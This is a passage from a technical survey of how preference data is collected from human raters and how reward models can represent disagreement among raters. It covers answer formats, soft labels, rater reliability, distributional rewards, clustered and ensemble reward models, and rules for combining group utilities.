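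Cherapanamjeri and colleagues also prove that the number of choices needed grows roughly with the square of the number of items, and that no method can do much better. The number they prove sufficient also depends on how rare the least common ordering of any three items is. If that ordering becomes half as frequent, the number grows by a factor of more than 16 million. This is an upper bound, and far fewer choices may be enough in practice. But a language model seldom writes the same response twice, so a developer would have to learn about kinds of response rather than individual ones.

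#### How splitting the choices can mislead

The format can do harm if the developer trains an ordinary reward model on the answers. In the example with two camps, suppose the developer splits each choice into two pairwise comparisons, with the chosen reply as the winner of both. The gentle reply beats the first frank reply in 50% of raters' answers and loses to it in 25%. The remaining 25% chose the other frank reply, so their answers don't compare these two. Because the two frank replies split their supporters' vote, the gentle reply appears to win two-thirds of the comparisons, although only half of the raters prefer it.

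The three-way version of the Bradley–Terry model is wrong in the same way if it uses the same scores for every rater. It fits the shares of 50%, 25% and 25% exactly, and so also predicts that two-thirds of raters prefer the gentle reply to either frank one. Best-of-three questions are therefore mainly useful with a model that allows raters to differ. This matters for Community Alignment, whose raters chose the best of four responses.

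Complete rankings avoid vote-splitting because each rater's ranking compares every pair of responses. If the developer splits the rankings into pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, the win rates stay the same, but the link between a rater's comparisons is lost unless the developer records which pairs came from the same ranking. Ranking three responses takes more work than comparing two, because the rater has to read a third response and decide which is second best as well as which is best.

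### Response time

A rater who strongly prefers one response will usually choose it quickly. Psychologists and neuroscientists describe this with the drift-diffusion model. It treats a rater's impression of two responses as a quantity that starts at zero and fluctuates randomly, while drifting at a speed v towards the preferred response. The rater chooses the first response when the impression reaches b and the second when it reaches −b. The drift v is the difference in utility, and b measures the rater's caution. The chance of choosing the first response is

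σ(2 · b · v),

which is the Bradley–Terry model with a score gap of 2bv. But the drift-diffusion model also predicts how long the choice takes. The impression moves at an average speed of v, so v times the average time equals the average value at which it stops. That value is b times the difference between the chances of choosing each response. Therefore

average time = b · (chance of first − chance of second) / v.

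Suppose b is 1 and an indifferent rater takes one unit of time on average. In the earlier example of the offensive reply, the majority, who prefer it by half a point, take 0.98 units on average, and the offended minority, who dislike it by 10.5 points, take 0.19. If the minority disliked the reply by only 3 points, they would still nearly always reject it, but would take 0.60 units. Response times can therefore be used to distinguish dislike from outrage, which is hard to do from choices alone.

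*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses this to estimate a group's average preference. Its formula converts each choice and its time into an estimated lead for the chosen response. With b at 1, a choice after 0.2 units counts as a lead of 8 points, one after 0.5 units as 2 points, and one after a full unit as 0.3 points. A single estimate is crude, because a nearly indifferent rater sometimes answers fast, but for a rater with any given preference, the estimates average out to the true lead. Averaging the estimates across raters therefore gives the group's average lead, however much raters differ, even if each answers only once and anonymously.

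In practice, the developer doesn't know b but can estimate it from the fastest answers, because very fast answers become rarer as raters become more cautious. Echenique and colleagues prove that, given enough answers, their method recovers the average weight that raters give to each feature. The method can then find the response with the highest average utility, so its distortion is 1. Gölz and colleagues' lower bound of about η/2 doesn't apply, because it assumes that the developer sees only the choices.

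The evidence from real people comes from an existing dataset in which 98 people made 13,793 choices between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one after a delay of up to a year. Echenique and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to amount and delay, averaged these weights, and tried to recover the direction of the average from anonymous samples of the choices. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, the Bradley–Terry model levelled off at about 0.993 to 0.994, while the method that used response times reached 0.998 with 5,000 choices. The improvement had little practical effect because, with only two features, pooled choices alone already gave nearly the right answer.

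Judging a chatbot's answers differs from this task in ways that could matter a lot. When one answer is several times as long as the other, as in the necklace example, raters would spend most of the response time reading. The model can allow for time before the decision begins, and Echenique and colleagues discuss how to adjust for it. But people read at different speeds and may make up their minds before they finish. The method also assumes that all raters are equally cautious, so a hasty rater with a mild preference would appear to have a strong one.

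Developers can record response times with almost no effort and without identifying raters. Echenique and colleagues note that standard datasets for language models don't yet include these times, and recommend that developers start collecting them.

### Accepting or rejecting each response

All the formats so far compare responses with each other. Raters can instead mark each response as acceptable or not, and accept as many as they like. This shows whether a response is good enough, which comparisons can't show. It also shows whether raters who prefer different responses would accept each other's favourites. If raters split 50–50 between a frank reply and a gentle one, the win rate is the same whether they would all accept both replies or each half would reject the other's choice.

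However, accepting or rejecting each option leaves out most comparisons between options. *Identifiable Preference Types and Optimal Menu-Choice Experiments* (2026) describes such an answer as comparing each option with an outside option, such as taking none of them. The answer shows which options the person prefers to the outside option, but not how they rank the options they accept or those they reject. If a rater accepts every response, the developer learns nothing about how to improve on any of them.

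In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked participants in Malaysia to judge separately whether each of three responses to a prompt was acceptable. They chose the country because its ethnic, religious and regional groups may reasonably judge the same answer differently. They based the prompts on local online discussions about topics such as religion, language policy and work. Three language models each wrote one response to every prompt. The analysis covers 20 participants and 107 prompts, with three participants randomly assigned to each prompt. Participants also gave a brief reason for their judgments. The instructions said that they could accept any number of responses and that there was no single correct answer.

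For all but one prompt, at least two of the three participants accepted the same response. For 85 prompts (79%), two or more responses each had a majority. Chua and colleagues call the additional responses "hidden consensus" because training that aims for a single winner would discard them. They argue that the result shows several valid points of view coexist.

The 79% figure is weak evidence for this claim, because participants accepted most of what they saw. They accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 64.9%. Suppose every judgement had been an independent random draw with a 64.9% chance of acceptance. The chance that at least two of three participants accept a given response is then

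0.649³ + 3 · 0.649² · 0.351 = 0.717.

Applying the same formula to the three responses gives the chance that at least two of them have a majority:

0.717³ + 3 · 0.717² · 0.283 = 0.805.

Random acceptance would therefore produce about 86 such prompts, and the study found 85. A stricter test gives a similar result. Two or more responses were acceptable to all three participants for 23 prompts, compared with about 20 expected by chance.

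Chua and colleagues considered whether some participants accepted responses indiscriminately. Participants agreed with the majority in 71% to 100% of their judgements, and those who accepted more responses agreed no less often. But each participant was one of only three voters. When someone accepts a response, only one of the other two has to accept it to make a majority, which would happen 88% of the time by chance. High agreement with the majority therefore doesn't rule out indiscriminate acceptance.

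They also report that choosing a single winner for each prompt distorts how popular the responses seem. The first response won for 57 prompts and the second for 36, although participants accepted the second slightly more often overall. But responses tied for most accepted on 44 of the 107 prompts, and the rule for breaking those ties may explain much of the difference in wins.

The calculation shows only that a high overall acceptance rate, rather than shared points of view, could explain the number of prompts with several majority-accepted responses. It doesn't show that participants answered at random. They gave reasons for their judgements, and Chua and colleagues quote some of them in support of responses that a single-winner rule would discard. For example, one participant accepted a second reading of a village proverb as a gentle cultural invitation. A better test would check whether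 particular responses attract more agreement than the overall acceptance rate predicts, and whether people who accept the same response give similar reasons.

The study does show that a forced choice hides many responses that people would accept. Participants accepted more than one of the three responses on 225 of 321 occasions (70%) and rejected all three on only six. Random acceptance at the same overall rate would have produced about 14 rejections of all three, so people may have tended to look for at least one response they could accept. If the researchers had asked only for the best response, the data would have contained one winner and two losers every time, even when the participant accepted all three.

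Like grades, acceptances depend on how strict each rater is. The strictest participant accepted an average of 1.33 responses per prompt and the most lenient 2.69. With three people per prompt, whether a response gets a majority can depend on who judges it. Participants were asked whether a response was acceptable to them in the Malaysian context, and they set their own standard. A developer could collect both acceptances and comparisons to learn which responses are good enough and which of those is better.

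### Whether pairwise questions produce better data

A long-standing argument for pairwise questions is that people find it easier to say which of two things is better than to score each one. Scores also reflect both a rater's opinion and their habits in using the scale. One rater's 3 out of 5 may mean the same as another's 4, but both can agree on which response is better.

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared scoring with pairwise comparison, using 150 Chinese paintings. Five experts judged each of three categories of painting on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. They scored every painting from 1 to 5 and also compared pairs of paintings, with ties allowed. For each format, the researchers used each expert's answers to rank the paintings and measured how well the experts' rankings agreed, with 1 meaning identical rankings. Agreement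 was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores. It was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality, and the difference tended to be larger for more subjective qualities.

The comparisons took much more work. The experts made 45,900 comparisons but gave only 3,750 scores, and part of the comparisons' advantage could come from averaging over so many answers. Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons still did better when they used equal numbers of judgements from each format. They also found that comparisons alone don't give stable scores. Two methods of converting comparisons into scores differed by an average of 0.28 points on the five-point scale, or 0.16 points when the researchers used some of the experts' scores as reference points.

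Dsouza and Kovatchev found no such advantage for language-model responses. Their raters, 33 members of a graduate computer science course, scored responses individually from 1 to 5 and, at another time, compared the same responses in pairs, with two raters judging each item. Agreement on which response was better was 0.40 for direct comparisons and 0.38 for preferences inferred from the scores, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.48 on the scores and 0.43 on the graded comparisons.

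The two studies differ in too many ways to say which difference matters most. The painting experts applied established criteria, and each of their rankings drew on hundreds of comparisons. The students had deliberately general instructions about "quality", and the researchers compared individual answers. The student study is closer to ordinary training data, which usually contain one or a few judgements per item. It gives developers little reason to expect pairwise questions alone to make raters more consistent.

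An answer format may raise agreement among raters by preventing them from expressing real differences, so higher agreement isn't always an advantage.

The answer format affects which items look contentious. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, only about a quarter of the items with strong disagreement in one format also had it in the other. A person's scores for a pair matched their direct comparison of it only 60% of the time, counting no preference as a possible result. A developer searching for prompts that divide people may therefore find a largely different set after changing the format.

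## Reward models that represent several raters

However a developer words the question, an ordinary reward model turns the answers into one score per response. It can't represent two camps that rank the same responses differently, even when the data show that both exist. Researchers have proposed several ways around this, and they need different kinds of data:

| Approach | What the model learns | Does it need linked data? |
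|---|---|---|
| Vote shares as labels | One score per response | No |
| Rater reliability | One score per response and one reliability per rater | Yes |
| Distributions | An average and a spread for each response | No, but it needs more than comparisons |
| Clusters and shared components | A separate score for each cluster or rater | Yes, in practice |
| Calibrated ensembles | Several reward models that split as raters do | No |

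### Vote shares as labels

The simplest change leaves the reward model alone and alters its training labels. Instead of recording only the majority's choice, the developer records the share p of raters who preferred response y to y′. This share is called a soft label. If d is the gap between the two scores, the logistic loss becomes

−p · log σ(d) − (1 − p) · log σ(−d).

Now suppose that n raters judged the pair, k of them preferred y, and the developer trains on each vote separately. Their losses add up to

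−k · log σ(d) − (n − k) · log σ(−d),

which is n times the soft-label loss, because p = k/n. The two methods are therefore identical if every pair has the same number of raters, as in MultiPref. In HelpSteer2, where the number varies from three to five, separate votes give more weight to the pairs with more raters.

Soft labels keep information that a majority vote discards but, like any pooled votes, they don't show whether the people who chose a frank reply also chose a long one.

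In tests, soft labels have mostly improved the probabilities that models predict. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with 3 billion parameters on vote shares and on majority labels. They measured accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark in which one response in each pair is known to be better. With MultiPref as the training data, accuracy was 71.7% for vote shares and 75.9% for majority labels. With HelpSteer3, it was 79.4% for vote shares and 77.7% for majority labels.

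The researchers also compared the predicted probabilities with people's actual choices on another benchmark, PPE-P, where always predicting 50% gives an average squared error of 0.25. After training on MultiPref, the model trained on vote shares did better than this baseline, with an error of 0.236, while the model trained on majority labels did worse, at 0.295. After training on HelpSteer3, both did worse than the baseline, at 0.267 with vote shares and 0.285 with majority labels.

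*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) made the same comparison with text classifiers on HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts in which three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. Training on vote shares didn't change accuracy, which was about 80% on posts where the raters agreed and 58% where they didn't. But on posts that raters had split between "hate speech" and "offensive", it lowered the models' average confidence in wrong answers from 71% to 65%.

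Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that changes in training can't fix the problem and developers should instead change how they collect labels, for example by using a graded scale of harm. Their accuracy figures only weakly support this, because a prediction counts as correct only if it matches the majority label. A model that predicted every two-to-one split perfectly would still rank the majority label first, so there is little reason to expect training on vote shares to raise accuracy. If the wider population is evenly divided over a post, the majority label among three raters is a matter of chance, and no model can predict it reliably.

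*What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) tests whether training on vote shares teaches a model where raters will disagree, using Arabic comments that raters had judged for sexism. It measures how well a model's uncertainty separates contested comments from unanimous ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Models trained on vote shares beat a simple word-frequency baseline by only 0.01 to 0.08.

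*FGD-Align* (Pan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains from using a more elaborate label in direct preference optimisation. The method converts graded answers into numbers between 0 and 1, combines them across raters and across criteria such as helpfulness and truthfulness, and uses the result in place of p. On MultiPref pairs with high agreement, accuracy rose from 79.5% with majority labels to 90.0%. The measure of how well the model separated contested pairs from agreed ones rose from 0.75 to 0.81, though the model scored 0.73 before any of this training.

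To compute this label, the method gives less weight to raters who are far from the consensus. With the paper's settings, the rater furthest from the consensus in a group of four gets about 7% of the weight, instead of the 25% they would have in a plain vote share. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the graded answers or from giving dissenting raters less weight.

### Reliability scores for raters

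Developers who know which answers came from the same rater can estimate how far to trust each one. The usual formula multiplies the score gap by a reliability β_i for rater i:

P(rater i prefers y to y′) = σ(β_i · (r(y) − r(y′))).

This β_i is unrelated to the penalty for drift. All raters share the same scores r. A rater with a large positive β_i nearly always chooses the higher-scoring response, and one with β_i near zero chooses almost at random. A rater with a negative β_i tends to choose the lower-scoring response, as someone might if they misread the instructions and marked the worse answer.

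Training estimates the scores and the reliabilities together. If a rater's choices agree with the current scores more often than the model predicts, the rater's reliability, β_i, rises, and if they agree less often, it falls. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to learn from raters whose answers are consistently backwards. Such a rater is more useful than one who answers at random. In one simulated walking task with only 500 comparisons, replacing one of three random raters with a reversed one raised the final score from 263 to 533.

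But the formula treats a rater with different values the same as one whose choices are reversed. Suppose 70% of raters prefer a frank reply to a gentle one by 2 points, and 30% prefer the gentle reply by 2 points. Each rater chooses their favourite 88% of the time, so the frank reply wins 65% of comparisons, and standard training gives it a lead of 0.63 points. A model with rater reliabilities can fit the data better by giving the frank reply a lead of 2 points and setting β_i to 1 for the majority and −1 for the minority.

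When someone in the minority chooses the gentle reply, the loss is now

−log σ(−1 · (r(gentle) − r(frank))) = −log σ(r(frank) − r(gentle)),

which is exactly the loss for a vote in favour of the frank reply. The minority's votes therefore count for the majority. With the drift penalty set to 0.1, standard training would multiply the odds of the frank reply by about 540. The reliability model would multiply them by nearly 500 million, as it would if all the raters had wanted frankness.

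Reversing every score and every reliability leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so the data alone can't show which camp of raters is reversed. Hosseini and colleagues start training with all scores at zero and all reliabilities equal, which lets the larger camp set the direction. They tested every mixture of reliable, random and reversed raters in simulated groups of ten. When reliable raters outnumbered reversed ones, for example by seven to three, the method found the intended direction about 99% of the time. When reversed raters were in the majority, it learnt the opposite direction.

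The starting point matters. When the scores began at large random values, a group of three reliable raters and one reversed rater produced the intended direction only 36% of the time. With the careful start, the method worked well on simulated robots. It succeeded about 85% of the time in a task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole and one rater in four was reversed, roughly twice the rate of the best other method that learnt from comparisons. All the raters in these experiments were simulated.

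Real minorities rarely disagree with the majority on everything, since nearly everyone prefers a fluent answer to a garbled one. Suppose a rater shares the majority's preference on 80% of pairs and has the opposite preference on 20%, with 2-point leads throughout. The best-fitting β_i is then about 0.49. The model doesn't reverse this rater's votes, but it gives all of them, including those on which everyone agrees, roughly half the usual influence on the scores. Some related methods prevent reversal by not allowing negative reliabilities, but a consistently opposed minority would then get a β_i of zero and have no influence.

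Reliability models suit projects in which raters apply a rubric and a dissenting answer is a mistake. If raters are meant to represent the public, these models can erase the disagreement the developer wanted to find.

### Rewards as distributions

A reward model can describe how much the value of a response varies, instead of judging the raters. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) introduced a method that gives each response a distribution of possible scores. The paper uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but isn't given to the reward model, such as who the rater is, the rater's mood, or the criterion that the developer asked them to apply.

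In the most common version, the distribution is a normal curve with average μ(y) and standard deviation s(y). The chance that y wins is

P(y preferred to y′) = Φ((μ(y) − μ(y′)) / √(s(y)² + s(y′)²)),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. A win rate near 50% can now mean that two responses have similar averages, or that at least one of them has a wide spread.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's public dataset, in which some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The method detected this difference without labels showing which criterion applied to each comparison. They also used the spread to defend against jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model comply with requests it should refuse. Many jailbreaks work by setting helpfulness against harmlessness, so a response that complies should have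 a wide spread.

A cautious developer can rank responses by a low percentile of their distributions instead of by their averages. Suppose complying has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, while refusing has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Refusing ranks higher by fifth percentile (−0.8 against −2.3), even though its average is lower. The researchers report that ranking by a low percentile greatly reduced how often the reward model favoured jailbroken responses.

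The same caution can hurt a minority. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot that could mention the Pell Grant, US aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users are well off and find this slightly annoying (−0.1 points), while the other 20% value it at 2 points. The average is 0.32 and the standard deviation is 0.84. A normal curve with these values has a fifth percentile of −1.06, so a cautious developer would leave the information out, although nobody loses more than 0.1 points by reading it. Because a normal curve is symmetrical, it can't show whether the spread comes from a few people who badly need the response or a few who strongly dislike it.

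#### Why comparisons don't fix the spread

Fang and colleagues point out that multiplying all the averages and standard deviations by the same number doesn't change the predicted choices. For instance, an average lead of 0.52 with a combined standard deviation of 1 gives a 70% win rate, and so does an average lead of 5.2 with a combined standard deviation of 10.

For one prompt, this is only a choice of units, and it doesn't affect which response ranks first, even when responses are ranked by a low percentile. But raters compare only responses to the same prompt, so each prompt can have different units, and comparisons alone can't show whether a question about religion divides people more than one about gardening. Fang and colleagues found that the averages and spreads learnt from comparisons were strongly correlated, which suggests that the model had not separated quality from disagreement.

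They propose two extra labels for individual responses, which they call anchors. Each says whether the response exceeds a fixed threshold, such as "acceptable" or "good". If the thresholds are τ₁ and τ₂, and the response exceeds them with probabilities q₁ and q₂, then

s(y) = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ(y) = τ₁ + s(y) · z₁,

where z₁ and z₂ are the values at which Φ equals q₁ and q₂. Suppose "acceptable" is at 0 and "good" is at 1. If 84% of judgements call a response acceptable and 50% call it good, its average is 1 and its standard deviation is 1. If only 69% call it acceptable and 50% call it good, the average is still 1, but the standard deviation is 2. The judgements can be anonymous, but everyone must use the same thresholds, which is as doubtful here as it is for graded answers.

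Adding anchors to the plain normal-curve model raised its RewardBench accuracy after training on MultiPref from 73.2% to between 78.4% and 82.1%, depending on the source of the anchors. After training on HelpSteer3, RewardBench accuracy rose from 78.7% to between 79.9% and 83.8%, and accuracy on people's choices in PPE-P rose from 60.3% to between 61.4% and 63.0%. The anchored models were also more reliable when the researchers trained a policy on their scores. With the plain normal-curve and majority-label models, the policy soon produced responses that the reward model overrated.

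But Fang and colleagues took the anchors from an existing reward model or from a language model acting as judge, not from people, and set the thresholds so that fixed shares of responses fell above and below them. The anchored models therefore learnt from a strong outside judge that the other models lacked, which alone could explain their higher accuracy. The learnt spread also partly describes variation in a machine's scores. To measure disagreement among people, a developer would have to ask many raters whether each response is acceptable and whether it is good.

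Even then, the spread would reflect both lasting differences between raters and inconsistency in individual raters' judgments. It can still be a useful warning, as when Zhang and colleagues used it to detect pairs that divided raters.

### Clusters and shared components

A developer who wants to serve different camps needs to know what each camp prefers as well as how far apart they are. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with two simulated coffee drinkers, one who likes iced coffee and one who likes it hot. A model trained on their pooled comparisons learns to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither enjoys. Similarly, when one simulated rater preferred short sentences and another preferred long ones, the trained language model wrote many more medium-length sentences than either rater would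 have.

The natural remedy is to train a reward model for each cluster of raters. If a share w_k of raters belongs to cluster k, the win rate becomes

P(y preferred to y′) = sum over clusters k of w_k · σ(r_k(y) − r_k(y′)).

Dumoulin and colleagues fitted a formula of this kind to the coffee example without knowing which drinker had made each choice, and it separated the two drinkers. The same approach failed on the sentences.

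Linked data make the task much easier, because a rater's answers show which cluster they belong to. Suppose there are two equal camps, one preferring frank replies and the other gentle ones, each by 2 points. After a rater chooses one frank reply, the odds that they belong to the frank camp are 7.4 to 1. After three, the odds are about 400 to 1. Questions on which the camps agree don't help to place the rater. Training can alternate between assigning raters to the clusters that best predict their answers and updating each cluster's reward model.

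The developer has to choose the number of clusters. Too few clusters will group together people who disagree, and too many will leave some clusters with too little data. Clustering also relies on people who agree about one topic agreeing about others, but someone may side with one group on politeness and another on politics.

#### Giving each rater a mixture

Low-rank reward models avoid assigning each rater to a single cluster. In Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), *LoRe*, a shared model gives each response a short list of scores R(y), one for each component of taste. Each rater has a list of weights w_i, and their personal reward is

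r_i(y) = w_i · R(y),

the weighted sum of the component scores. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. Suppose reply A scores 3 on one component and 0 on another, while reply B scores 1 and 2. A rater with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 values A at 2.4 and B at 1.2. A rater with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 values them at 0.9 and 1.7, and so prefers B. Clusters are the special case in which each rater puts all their weight on one component.

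The developer learns the components and the weights together from linked comparisons, using the ordinary logistic loss. For a new rater, the developer keeps the components fixed and learns only that rater's weights. This takes few answers because there are few weights to estimate. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) cites earlier work in which ten comparisons were enough. Bose and colleagues report that their method predicted new users' preferences better than earlier approaches did. One of those approaches gives each rater an ideal point and scores a response by its distance from that point. Another uses a separate neural network to summarise a rater's past choices.

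Freedman uses low-rank models to keep up with changing values. When a society's views shift, the developer asks new raters a small set of questions and adds their weights to the existing ones, without retraining the components. To test this, she simulates raters from three centuries. Her typical sixteenth-century traditionalist gives equality a weight of −1.0, while her typical twenty-first-century progressive gives it 1.2. She therefore allows negative weights, which let one component represent both a preference and its opposite.

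Fixed components can represent only tastes that the original data covered. If a new rater cares most about something on which the earlier raters never differed, such as whether a reply uses emoji, no choice of weights will capture it. More answers from that rater won't help unless the developer retrains the components. The components also have no labels, and many different sets of components make the same predictions, so a developer can't assume that one measures "warmth" and another "detail".

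#### Separate outputs for individual raters

A model can also have a separate last layer, or head, for each rater and share all its other layers between them. Muhumuza and colleagues built such a classifier for the 106 HateXplain raters who had labelled at least 50 training posts. On posts where raters agreed, its accuracy was 82.6%, slightly better than with majority labels. On disputed posts, its accuracy was 54.5%, compared with 57.9% with majority labels. On disputed posts that the majority had called offensive, accuracy fell from 45.4% with majority labels to 24.5% with separate heads.

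However, they averaged all 106 heads to make each prediction, so the test doesn't show whether each head had learnt to predict its own rater. When this model was wrong about posts that raters had split between "hate speech" and "offensive", its average confidence was 50%, compared with 71% for the majority-label model. Averaging many different heads tends to lower confidence on all posts, including easy ones, so the lower figure isn't necessarily an improvement.

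*What Majority Labels Hide* compares predictions with raters' own answers and reaches a similarly modest result. Training on individual raters' labels changed which comments the model got right more than it improved the model's overall agreement with the raters.

#### Adapting without further training

Large language models can often learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, so they may be able to adapt to a new rater without further training. The developer puts some of the rater's past comparisons in the prompt and asks the model to predict the next one. In the Arabic study, however, showing language models a few of a rater's labels did not consistently reproduce the raters' judgments better than asking for a single verdict.

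*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) proves that one simple model of this kind keeps making errors however many examples it is given. The model is a one-layer version of the transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. It multiplies each of the rater's past choices, recorded as 1 or −1, by the difference between the two responses' features. It then averages these products and applies a fixed linear transformation.

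The error appears even in a simple case with one feature and responses that always differ by one unit. A rater who gives the feature a weight of θ produces an average of 2σ(θ) − 1, which is 0.46 for a weight of 1, 0.91 for a weight of 3 and 0.995 for a weight of 6. If the model multiplies these averages by 2.16, it recovers the first rater's weight but estimates the others as 1.96 and 2.15 instead of 3 and 6. More examples make the averages more precise but don't correct this error.

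Sun and colleagues conclude that adaptation from binary choices is fundamentally impossible, even for more powerful transformers, but their proof doesn't support such a broad claim. The three averages in the example differ, so they determine the weights, and a model that could apply a curve instead of a fixed multiplier could recover those weights. Logistic regression, which Freedman uses to fit new raters, recovers such weights from the same kind of choices. Sun and colleagues propose adding response times, which reveal how strong a preference is and make the simple model's estimates correct. They report better predictions on simulated data and on existing records of human decisions.

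### Ensembles that split as the raters do

Most public datasets don't identify raters, which rules out most of the methods that model them separately. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose training several reward models whose disagreements match those of the raters. Each model j has a weight α_j, and the weights add up to 1. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses,

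total weight of the models that score y above y′ = share of raters who prefer y to y′.

If 60% of raters prefer the frank reply, models with 60% of the ensemble's weight should give it the higher score. A single reward model trained on vote shares can also predict 60%, but it always ranks the frank reply first. The ensemble keeps a ranking that puts the gentle reply first. The developer can train a policy on each ranking and let users choose a policy, show several answers, or combine the rewards in some other way.

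An ensemble with one accurate model for each rater would be perfectly calibrated but far too large. Halpern and colleagues prove that a small ensemble can come close to perfect calibration, for much the same reason that an opinion poll works. If we pick k raters at random and use the share of them who prefer y to estimate the share among all raters, the average squared error is at most 1/(4k). With 25 raters, the typical error is at most ten percentage points. But no efficient algorithm can find a perfectly calibrated ensemble in general, even with one prompt and exact win rates, unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

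Halpern and colleagues therefore build the ensemble one model at a time. The first model learns from the vote shares. Each later model learns from the remaining errors, so it concentrates on the pairs where the ensemble's split is furthest from the raters'. They then adjust the models' weights. If the first model always favours frank replies when only 60% of raters do, the next has to favour gentle ones. In theory, one rater per pair would be enough with plenty of data, because noise in the observed shares adds the same expected amount to every ensemble's error, but their experiments used several raters per pair.

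The researchers trained ensembles of eight models on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, a set of Reddit summaries and PersonalLLM, whose ratings come from models rather than people. They compared each ensemble with the best possible single model that gives all the weight to one response in each pair. In all four cases, ensembles of two to four models had a smaller squared error than that single model on new prompts, and going beyond about six models reduced the error little further.

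This standard is easy to beat when raters often disagree. Suppose a share m of raters chooses the more popular response. A model that always backs the majority has a squared error of (1 − m)², while one that always predicts an even split has an error of (m − ½)². The second error exceeds the first by m − ¾, so predicting an even split does better whenever the average majority is below 75%. The average is 63% in MultiPref and 74% in HelpSteer2. Two models that ranked all responses in opposite orders, with equal weights, would therefore beat the standard on both datasets without learning anything about the raters.

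The result on the Reddit summaries, where the average majority is 84%, is more convincing because a coin toss would do much worse than the single model. Halpern and colleagues also show that the models in each ensemble rank responses quite differently. The eight models are therefore not copies of one another, but unreliable models would also rank responses differently.

An ensemble could reproduce the right vote shares while including a model with extreme views. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove such models without losing too much calibration, but the guarantee applies only to models that disagree with raters more than twice as often as the best possible model. In MultiPref, even a model that always sided with the majority would disagree with 37% of raters' choices, so a model would have to disagree with at least 74% of them to count as extreme.

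The models in a calibrated ensemble also don't have to correspond to real groups of people. Suppose half of all raters want long, frank replies and the other half want short, gentle ones. The two groups rank all responses in opposite orders, so every comparison splits 50–50. An ensemble with one model that favours short, frank replies and another that favours long, gentle ones can also split 50–50 on every pair. It is perfectly calibrated, but a user who chose either model would get replies that match no rater's taste. Halpern and colleagues accept that anonymous comparisons can't reveal the true mixture of raters, and aim only for an ensemble that fits the vote shares. In this example, knowing which pairs of answers came from the same rater would be enough to expose the mistake.

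## Turning many raters' rewards into one training objective

A developer with a separate reward model for each camp could train a policy for each, but often all users share one policy. Someone then has to decide how to combine the rewards, and the decision matters even if every reward model is perfect. In an earlier example, response y had a utility of 2 for everyone, while y′ had a utility of 3 for half the raters and 1 for the other half. Four common rules score them as follows:

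| Rule | y | y′ |
|---|---|---|
| Average utility | 2 | 2 |
| Utility of the worst-off group | 2 | 1 |
| Product of the two groups' utilities | 4 | 3 |
| Average minus half the standard deviation | 2 | 1.5 |

The averages tie, and the other three rules choose y. Economists call the rule based only on the worst-off group "max-min", because it maximises the minimum. They call the product "Nash welfare", after the mathematician John Nash.

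The rules differ in how much weight they give to a small gain for each group. Starting from y′, the average gives equal weight to a gain for either group. The product gives a gain for the group at 1 three times the weight of the same gain for the group at 3, and in this example so does the average with a penalty for spread. Max-min gives no weight to a gain for the group at 3.

A penalty for spread can count against a response that harms nobody. If everyone starts with the same utility and one rater in ten gains a point, the average rises by 0.1 and the standard deviation by 0.3. With a penalty of half the standard deviation, the score falls by 0.05.

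Some of these rules need information that comparisons can't supply. We could add any constant to one group's utilities without contradicting the data. This wouldn't change which response has the highest average utility, but it could change which group is worst off. In the earlier example of a college-admissions chatbot, mentioning a grant for low-income students lowers well-off users' utility by 0.1 and raises low-income users' utility by 2. If everyone has a utility of 1 without the mention, max-min leaves it out, because well-off users would drop to 0.9. If low-income users start at 0 instead, raters would make the same choices, but max-min includes the mention because the lowest utility rises from 0 to 0.9.

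Averaging utilities requires a common unit for everyone. Multiplying them does not, because doubling one group's utilities doubles the product for every response and so leaves the ranking of responses unchanged. But the product requires a starting level from which to measure utilities, which the average does not.

### The case for averaging

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved that, under two conditions, society must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of individual utilities. Society's preferences, including those between gambles, must follow the standard axioms of expected utility, and society must be indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses this theorem to justify judging a trained model by such a sum. The theorem does not specify the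 weights, so giving everyone equal weight requires a separate argument.

People who reject averaging usually reject the condition about gambles. Suppose a frank reply has a utility of 3 for one camp and 1 for the other, and a gentle reply has the reverse. If the two replies are equally good for society, the axioms require a coin toss between them to be equally good too. Max-min, applied to expected utilities, rates each reply at 1 and the coin toss at 2. People who think it fairer to give both camps an equal chance will side with max-min, while those who care only about how people end up will side with Harsanyi, because one camp gets 1 whichever way the coin lands.

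Averaging can also protect a minority with a lot at stake. If 20% of the chatbot's users have low incomes, mentioning the grant raises average utility by 0.32, so maximizing average utility means mentioning it. A majority vote would leave it out if raters always choose what they prefer.

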